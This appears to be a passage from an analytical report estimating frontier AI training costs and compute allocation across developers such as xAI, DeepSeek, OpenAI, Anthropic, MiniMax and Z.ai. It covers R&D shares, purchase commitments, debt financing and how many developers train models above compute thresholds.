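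The estimates for Grok 4 are not fully consistent either. Performing 5e26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require 57% utilisation at the usual 16-bit precision, above the typical range of 30–50%. If the compute figure is right and utilisation was typical, the run took 280 to 470 million chip-hours and would have cost about $560 million to $940 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

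Less evidence has been available since early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Test scores are a poor substitute, because when Epoch AI used them to estimate compute for models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and 4.6 for one DeepSeek model. The method also fails for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the compute they use to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP has no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

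In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Some later models, such as GPT-5, used less compute. Transformer, a publication on AI, reports that each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5's pre-training at around 1e27 FLOP. OpenAI broke that pattern, so a developer's newest model is not always its most expensive to train.

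At least one developer has probably matched or passed Grok 4's level, though, given how much hardware has arrived since. A run using a third of Colossus 2 for 90 days would take about 1.1 billion H100-hours, more than four times Grok 4's total, and cost $2.2 billion at $2 per H100-hour. No public evidence confirms a run of that size. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a consultancy's estimate that training programmes for the 2026 generation cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

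### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that reportedly came close to the best models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to handle longer text took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

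DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3e24 FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The reported hours imply about 35% utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported.

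The $5.6 million is the rental value of V3's final training run. At the illustrative $40,000 per chip from the first section, the amortised cost would be about $4 million before energy, and buying the cluster would cost $82 million. None of these figures includes staff or the research behind the model. SemiAnalysis points out that Multi-Head Latent Attention, one of DeepSeek's main innovations, took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. It is confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, at least 90 times the headline figure. But that hardware also served other models and experiments, so calling $500 million the cost of V3 would be just as misleading.

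An even smaller figure, $294,000, circulated for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model. It is only about 5% of the combined training cost. The $530,000 figure for M1, a reasoning model from MiniMax, also leaves out earlier training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists it as the cost of three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. Before that, MiniMax had continued pre-training an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $4 million at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

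DeepSeek's cost looks less exceptional next to the cost of other final training runs. Anthropic put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a "few tens of millions" of dollars, perhaps five or ten times as much. That is a large gap, but much smaller than the one you get by comparing DeepSeek's cost with a company's whole budget. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, less than V3's cost.

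Runs like these can be cheap even as frontier costs rise, because better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to match existing capabilities while frontier developers spend more to exceed them. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that reproducing a 2023 model in 2026 would cost less than $10 million, compared with tens of millions for the original training.

DeepSeek's costs have also risen. Its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kili Technology, a training-data supplier, reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. These figures imply 9.7e24 FLOP, about three times V3's compute. At 30% utilisation, pre-training would have cost about $18 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or $25 million at the October 2026 H100 price. Pre-training used roughly a fiftieth of the compute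 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which was released nine months earlier.

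## How much of a developer's compute goes into training?

Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's R&D compute. They took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Estimates for two Chinese developers are about an eighth for Z.ai and just under a quarter for MiniMax. R&D as a whole took most of the compute budget at every developer with public figures for 2024 or 2025, but that may be changing as these developers gain customers.

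### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. These put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. It then added research and training together, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them, to get about $5 billion of R&D compute. If OpenAI had spread the research costs over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

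Epoch AI compared OpenAI's R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs for models the company released or announced in the year to March 2025. Those runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the spending, with GPT-4.5 accounting for about $390 million. All the others, including GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models, cost about $90 million in total, taking the midpoints of Epoch AI's compute ranges and assuming 30% utilisation and $2 an hour.

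The estimated share of R&D spending that went to final training runs therefore depends heavily on the cost of GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 an hour, the top of all three ranges, it cost $1.2 billion, and final runs took about a quarter of R&D spending. At the bottom of all three ranges, it cost $130 million, and the share was about 4%. All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the true share is probably well inside those limits.

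The investor documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considers the overall spending plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly made large losses.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, using spending figures from the companies' listing documents instead of leaks. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the compute of its models and compared it with the company's disclosed R&D spending, which was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai.

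A developer pays for most of a model's R&D before releasing it, so the estimates compare a year of spending with the models released in the year starting three months later. For MiniMax, they compare spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with releases in 2025. For Z.ai, they compare spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025. The choice of lag matters when spending is growing fast. If a developer's R&D spending triples every year, moving the spending period back another three months makes the bill about a quarter smaller and the share spent on final training runs about a third larger.

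Denain and Wu then ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw sampled a utilisation, a price per chip-hour and, for models with incomplete data, an amount of compute. Within a draw, every model had the same price per chip-hour, and all training of the same kind had the same utilisation, because these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in price and utilisation therefore don't cancel out across models. For example, if chips were more expensive than the central estimate, every run was too.

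The median estimate of final training runs' share of R&D compute spending was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, or about $32 million and $27 million. The MiniMax figure is less certain because the company has not published the compute used for Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu's median estimate of the model's cost is $18 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. If it cost $51 million, final runs would have taken nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the share for the rest of the company, because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

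The totals have problems too. Epoch AI elsewhere says MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, which can't be right if the company spent $141 million in the twelve months to September. If the twelve-month figure is too low, MiniMax's 22.6% is too high. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true proportion is probably somewhat below 12.3%.

### What the other compute buys

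Most of the rest goes into experiments to decide what to train. Each experiment uses little compute, but developers run many of them. A hundred tests that each use 1% of the final run's compute use as much in total as the run itself. Before a large run, developers also do "derisking runs", which are smaller versions meant to expose problems while fixing them still takes little compute.

AI agents now do some of this work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That percentage measures work rather than compute, but running the agents takes chips on top of those used for the experiments they start.

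Agents also make it harder to separate R&D from inference. When a developer runs a model to write its code, test a new system or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, the chips perform inference, but the purpose is R&D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for how AI companies could report their use of compute, puts these uses in a separate category called internal inference. It also separates out the customer conversations that a company later uses for training. A company that counted all of this as inference would report a lower R&D share than one that sorted compute by purpose.

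### Equal spending can mean unequal compute

All these proportions are shares of spending. Final runs perform more arithmetic per dollar than experiments, which leave chips idle more often. If final runs achieve 30% utilisation and all other R&D achieves 15%, final runs that account for 10% of R&D compute spending perform about 18% of the FLOP.

Reinforcement learning has low utilisation because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu estimate it at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. A final run with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore have average utilisation no higher than that of the experiments that preceded it.

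### R&D compared with inference

Four developers have public estimates of how they divide compute spending between R&D and inference. The table uses figures from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $53 million |
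| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | $3.7 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $4.5 billion |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents and are the most reliable. OpenAI's inference figure presumably leaves out Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models. If Microsoft spent as much on running them as OpenAI did, the combined R&D share was 58%.

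Anthropic's figures are based on a December 2025 report by The Information, which described the company's projections as optimistic and gave $4.1 billion for training models. Epoch AI derived the inference cost from projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of compute for serving customers. The company later reported revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, close to the projection, but the split between training and inference compute is still second-hand.

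### Does the R&D share fall as customers multiply?

Inference compute rises with use, while R&D compute depends on how much a developer can afford and chooses to spend. As a developer gains customers, the R&D share should fall unless the R&D budget grows as fast as inference spending. In the table, the developers with higher revenue have lower R&D shares, as expected. But MiniMax and OpenAI have similar shares even though OpenAI's annual revenue was around fifty times as large, so revenue can't be the only factor.

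Anthropic's share-offering documents show how one company's compute spending changed relative to its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose 14-fold over the same period, from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

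The filing combines R&D and inference in one expense line, but the total still limits how the spending could have been divided between them. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, inference would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire compute bill. Inference must therefore have become much cheaper relative to revenue. The next table shows how the bill for the second quarter of 2026, which was 48 cents per dollar of revenue, would divide at different inference costs.

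| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | R&D share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| 19 cents | 60% |
| 30 cents | 38% |
| 40 cents | 17% |

To keep its R&D share at 60%, Anthropic would have needed to cut inference costs per dollar of revenue by more than two-thirds. A cut that large is possible. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes a threefold drop in serving costs as normal for a new model generation. But the drop would have to apply to nearly all customers, without price cuts offsetting it, so the R&D share has more likely fallen.

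Spending on R&D compute can rise even as its share falls. At a 30% share, Anthropic would have spent about $2.7 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of $2.1 billion per half-year in 2025. According to the same interview summary, Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure spending reached nearly $10 billion, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Revenue was $17.0 billion, so spending interrupted the trend by rising again, to almost 59 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year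 ones. Higher prices, more R&D and more inference could each have contributed to the rise, but the combined figure doesn't show how much each added.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own compute

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its R&D compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It appeared days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore help enforce an agreement to slow down.

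In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D. Sources disagree about what a second figure for that week, 12%, measures. IT之家 and 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describe it as safety research's share of the compute used for AI-led R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led work's share of all R&D compute. The first reading is more likely, since both of the more detailed accounts give it. If the second were correct, AI-led research would have used about an eighth of Anthropic's R&D compute, and the figure would be much more important for compute demand.

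IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also leaves out compute for safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a small percentage doesn't necessarily mean little effort.

The percentages cover only R&D, which is the bigger omission for estimating total training compute. They don't show how Anthropic divides its chips between R&D and customers, or what share of the R&D compute goes into final training runs. A single week would be a poor guide to that last share anyway, since a large run can occupy many chips for months and then free them all at once.

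Dean and Larsen propose a report, published every two weeks and checked by an outside auditor, that would cover all of a company's compute, including customer service, safeguards, R&D and idle chips. Idle chips, which include spares and new equipment not yet in use, can add to a developer's bill without doing any training. The report would show the R&D share directly, but it would need a separate line for final training runs to show how much of the R&D compute goes into released models.

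### From a training run to a year of R&D

Dividing a developer's yearly R&D compute by the compute used in its final runs gives a multiplier for estimating R&D compute when only the final runs have public estimates. The last column of the table assumes that other R&D has half the utilisation of final runs.

| Developer | Multiplier in dollars | Multiplier in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 5.7 |
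| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.7 |

For a leading developer, reasonable central values for the multiplier are about 10 in dollars and 5 or 6 in FLOP, but only OpenAI's 2024 figures support them directly. Under the extreme assumptions for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's dollar multiplier could be anywhere from 4 to 23. The central values could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

The multiplier applies to all of a year's final runs combined. Outsiders can often estimate only the largest run, and the multiplier for that run alone has to be higher. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 13 times the midpoint cost estimate for GPT-4.5. Anthropic's $4.1 billion in 2025 was about 15 times the estimated $280 million for Claude Opus 4, although the uncertainty in that model's compute alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 46.

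The ratio of R&D compute spending to the cost of a final training run also changes from year to year. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 was $9 billion, although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-5's run also cost less than $390 million, the 2025 budget was more than 23 times its cost. Applying the 2024 multiplier to GPT-5 would have predicted a fall in R&D compute spending in a year when it nearly doubled. A figure for total R&D compute spending, where one exists, is a better starting point than the cost of any single run.

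The same breakdown gives a better estimate of the illustrative 2025 total for five developers. If a tenth of their $30 billion went into final runs at 30% utilisation, those runs performed about 1.6e27 FLOP. At 15% utilisation, the other $27 billion bought about 7.2e27 FLOP. The total is about 8.8e27 FLOP, a little over half of the 1.6e28 from assuming 30% utilisation throughout.

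## What makes a developer spend more?

Anthropic's compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has grown about fourfold a year since, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, up from $16 billion in 2025. Both companies' spending includes inference.

| Anthropic | Compute spending | Revenue |
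|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

The 2025 compute figure comes from press reports, and the other figures come from Anthropic's share-offering documents. The split between the first two quarters of 2026 relies on Parekh's calculation that compute cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter.

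### Commitments and spending

A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for future capacity, and it becomes spending as the supplier delivers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before the company sold shares to the public, puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. According to Rijo's quotation from the filing, substantially all of this is for compute and infrastructure. At the third-quarter spending rate of about $40 billion a year, it would take 22 years to spend.

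A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $100 billion over those 12 months. Existing commitments cover roughly 70% of that. Over the period to the end of 2030, they average about $106 billion a year, less than three times the current rate. The $900 billion is therefore not evidence that fourfold growth will continue, which would require Anthropic to sign many more contracts.

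The totals also go out of date quickly. In September, Parekh compared $517 billion of compute deals at Anthropic with $750 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its first filing on 26 October and the amendment a week later.

### Expected returns from a better model

A developer has reason to spend another dollar on R&D if it expects the resulting models to earn more than a dollar of extra profit after the cost of serving customers. The evidence for that has to come from what earlier models earned, because scaling laws don't predict profit.

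*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes two cases in which better models were followed by a jump in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to $1 billion a year during 2023. In late 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and coding agents became useful enough to attract a much larger market. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

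Anthropic's accounts suggest that its earlier R&D has paid off. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue exceeded its total compute spending by about $6.0 billion, more than the estimated $4.1 billion it spent on R&D compute in all of 2025. These figures leave out staff and other costs, and some of the revenue came from models that also needed R&D in 2026. The comparison also measures the average return, while the decision to spend more depends on the return from the next dollar.

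Competition reduces that return. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. When rivals have similar models, part of the benefit of a better model goes to customers through lower prices.

The return also depends on why revenue is growing. You and Bye distinguish progress in the models from diffusion, the spread of existing models to new users. Revenue from diffusion would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, so it is a weak reason to train bigger ones. But if each new level of ability opens up a new market, as coding agents seem to have done, further training would bring in more revenue. Both have contributed to revenue growth since 2023, but it isn't possible to tell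 how much each contributed from revenue figures alone.

### Revenue

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI's share of the August figure was over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because when customers buy tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

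Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which produces better AI, in a feedback loop described by You and Bye. But current revenue can't have paid for all the growth so far. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was almost one and a half times its revenue, and OpenAI's bill of $16 billion was also more than its annualized revenue that August.

Compute spending and revenue have grown at different rates from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and its compute spending grew about 60%. In the third quarter, its revenue grew 47% and its compute spending grew about 80%.

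A developer's spending depends more on the revenue it expects than on its current revenue, because it has to order capacity long before using it. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company arranges capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. Spending also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak.

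A standard model from inventory planning shows the trade-off. Suppose long-term compute costs c per unit whether the developer uses it or not, and the developer can cover any shortage by renting at a higher short-term price p. The cheapest plan is to commit to the amount of capacity at which

probability that demand turns out lower = 1 − c/p

If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, the developer should commit to the 33rd percentile of its demand forecast. If it costs twice as much, the developer should commit to the median. Committing to the 10th percentile is cheapest only if short-term compute costs about 11% more.

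Anthropic says the difference is currently significant, so its caution has probably been expensive. But the formula minimises average cost and leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, and that risk gives a young company a good reason to commit to less. Rising short-term prices make larger commitments more attractive, even if expected demand stays the same. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through its own dedicated infrastructure.

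### Outside finance

When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages as the equipment arrives, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The debt has three parts, which have different interest rates and different protection provided by Broadcom, the TPU supplier.

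| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It then covers remaining losses on A1 and A2, up to a reported $29 billion. Part B lenders are repaid last, and they charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders. On A2's $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much, because A2 would be safer than B even without it.

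The other roughly $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them from their owners and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with that promise, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI attributes this rate partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

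Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's case shows that a developer can obtain equipment worth several times its annual revenue. But 87% of the TPU debt depended on support from suppliers, which profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs.

Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment in the same way by 2028. At up to $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost as much as $700 billion. Either the suppliers would have to guarantee most of that, or lenders would have to accept much more risk than they did in the first deal.

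Suppliers also buy equity in developers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, when Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over ten years. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists $15 billion from large cloud companies in one of Anthropic's funding rounds, along with investments from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. In November, Anthropic set terms for a public offering of up to $64.35 billion and a separate $26 billion share placement.

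Outside finance lets a developer spend before it has the revenue. Anthropic's willingness to sign a lease still depends on the returns it expects, because it has to make the payments whether or not its models earn enough to cover them.

### Fear of falling behind

Developers may also spend more because their rivals do. In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a letter that presented its computing capacity as an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic announced the Amazon agreement a week later. The companies are unlikely to have negotiated a ten-year, $100 billion contract in a week, although the timing fits a race. A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic needed the capacity. Axios had reported earlier that month that Anthropic was short of servers and that paying customers were facing usage limits and outages.

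Anthropic had previously been willing to spend less than its rivals. Taekim's newsletter piece *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes Amodei as saying in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks). In February 2026 he said Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some others. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic made most of its largest commitments after its customer numbers had multiplied, which suggests that customer demand mattered more than OpenAI's lead.

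SpaceXAI is a clearer counterexample. It probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, yet SpaceX has since rented capacity to two rivals, Anthropic and Google. If fear of falling behind were the main driver, SpaceXAI would more likely have kept those chips for its own models.

Rivalry can still increase spending indirectly, because a developer that runs short of compute may lose customers to competitors. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of revenue, because in both cases the developer buys compute to serve customers it would otherwise lose.

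### AI that does research

The amount of compute that research agents themselves use is growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, because a year of it would multiply usage about 4,000-fold.

Agents can also increase demand for the compute that tests their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

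progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and research labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If both double, progress doubles. The extra progress from one more unit of compute is

0.45 × (labour ÷ compute)^0.55

multiplied by a constant. Doubling effective labour therefore makes each extra unit of compute worth 46% more, because researchers with more ideas than they can test gain more from being able to test another one. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the developer should keep buying until compute has doubled too.

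In this model, a 10% rise in the price of compute cuts the amount the developer wants by about 16%, with labour and the value of progress held constant. If the R&D budget is fixed, the best split is 55% for labour and 45% for compute, however productive the labour becomes. More productive labour therefore increases spending on compute only if the developer can expand its budget, which requires revenue or outside finance.

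This model is part of a disagreement about why Anthropic's progress has accelerated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase R&D compute in proportion. After accounting for the extra compute, he puts AI's share below 50%.

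A rough calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose METR's 80% includes the effect of extra compute that Anthropic bought because its researchers had become more productive. If labour and compute grew by the same factor, the exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%, on a logarithmic scale. AI labour then directly contributes 55% of 80%, or 44%, of the acceleration.

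Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the progress that followed. The distinction matters for policy. Tadepalli argues that a large contribution from compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict R&D compute.

Public accounts combine Anthropic's R&D compute with inference, so they can't confirm how much R&D compute it added. But AI-led research can't explain most of the increase in total spending since 2023, because Anthropic was already spending at 31 times its 2023 rate by the first quarter of 2026, and Claude led almost none of its R&D work as late as February. AI-led research could be a much bigger driver from now on, since Claude led about a quarter of that work by August.

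### Which drivers could reverse?

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company blamed the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not mean that Anthropic can't afford its compute. However, its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, a drop Nolan attributes largely to short-term compute.

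Short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's compute spending. They are the easiest part to cut, since Anthropic can let them expire if growth slows or long-term capacity becomes available. Replacing them with cheaper capacity would lower the bill without reducing the amount of compute, so spending could fall even if demand didn't.

Revenue growth is the driver most likely to weaken. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, a pace of about 4.6-fold a year, which is still faster than the long-run growth of its compute spending. But its revenue must keep growing if it is to cover the company's commitments. Anthropic has $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than the $68 billion it would earn in a year at its third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers,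 unlike Anthropic, can leave at any time.

A slump would probably reduce new contracts well before it reduced payments on existing ones. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at $70.7 billion a year. Some contracts may require it to pay for unused capacity. If customers left, using that capacity for R&D would cost little extra, so training compute could rise for a while as revenue fell. Anthropic could also try to rent out the capacity, as some AI startups were reportedly doing in late November.

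Finance could reverse more suddenly, because each new deal depends on how lenders judge the previous ones. If Anthropic missed its lease payments, Broadcom could find another user for the TPUs. The greater effect would be on the next data centres, since lenders would probably ask for higher interest or more support from suppliers. Developers that rely on borrowing would then have to limit their growth to what revenue and share sales could fund, even if they still expected good returns from better models.

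## How many organisations train the largest models?

By mid-2025 at least 12 developers had trained a model above 1e25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's estimates put only two of them, xAI and Anthropic, above 1e26. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a final run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $19 million and one of 1e26 FLOP about $190 million, so most organisations that can afford the smaller run cannot afford the larger one.

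### Different thresholds, different counts

The 12 developers come from Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP. The list has numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the models, and the table shows how many of those 25 exceed each higher threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1e25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2e25 | 16 | 8 |
| 5e25 | 6 | 5 |
| 1e26 | 2 | 2 |

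Doubling the threshold to 2e25 removes Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia. At 5e25 only the five leading developers remain, and Meta is among them only because of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. The eight models without numerical estimates all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they could change the number of developers only in the last row.

Many models are close to the 1e25 FLOP threshold. Fourteen of the 25 estimates are no more than three times the threshold, and some could be wrong by more than that. *Notable AI models*, from Our World in Data, gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of ten either way for estimates in Epoch AI's middle confidence class. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, took about 9.7e24 FLOP, so post-training that added about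 3% would put it over the threshold.

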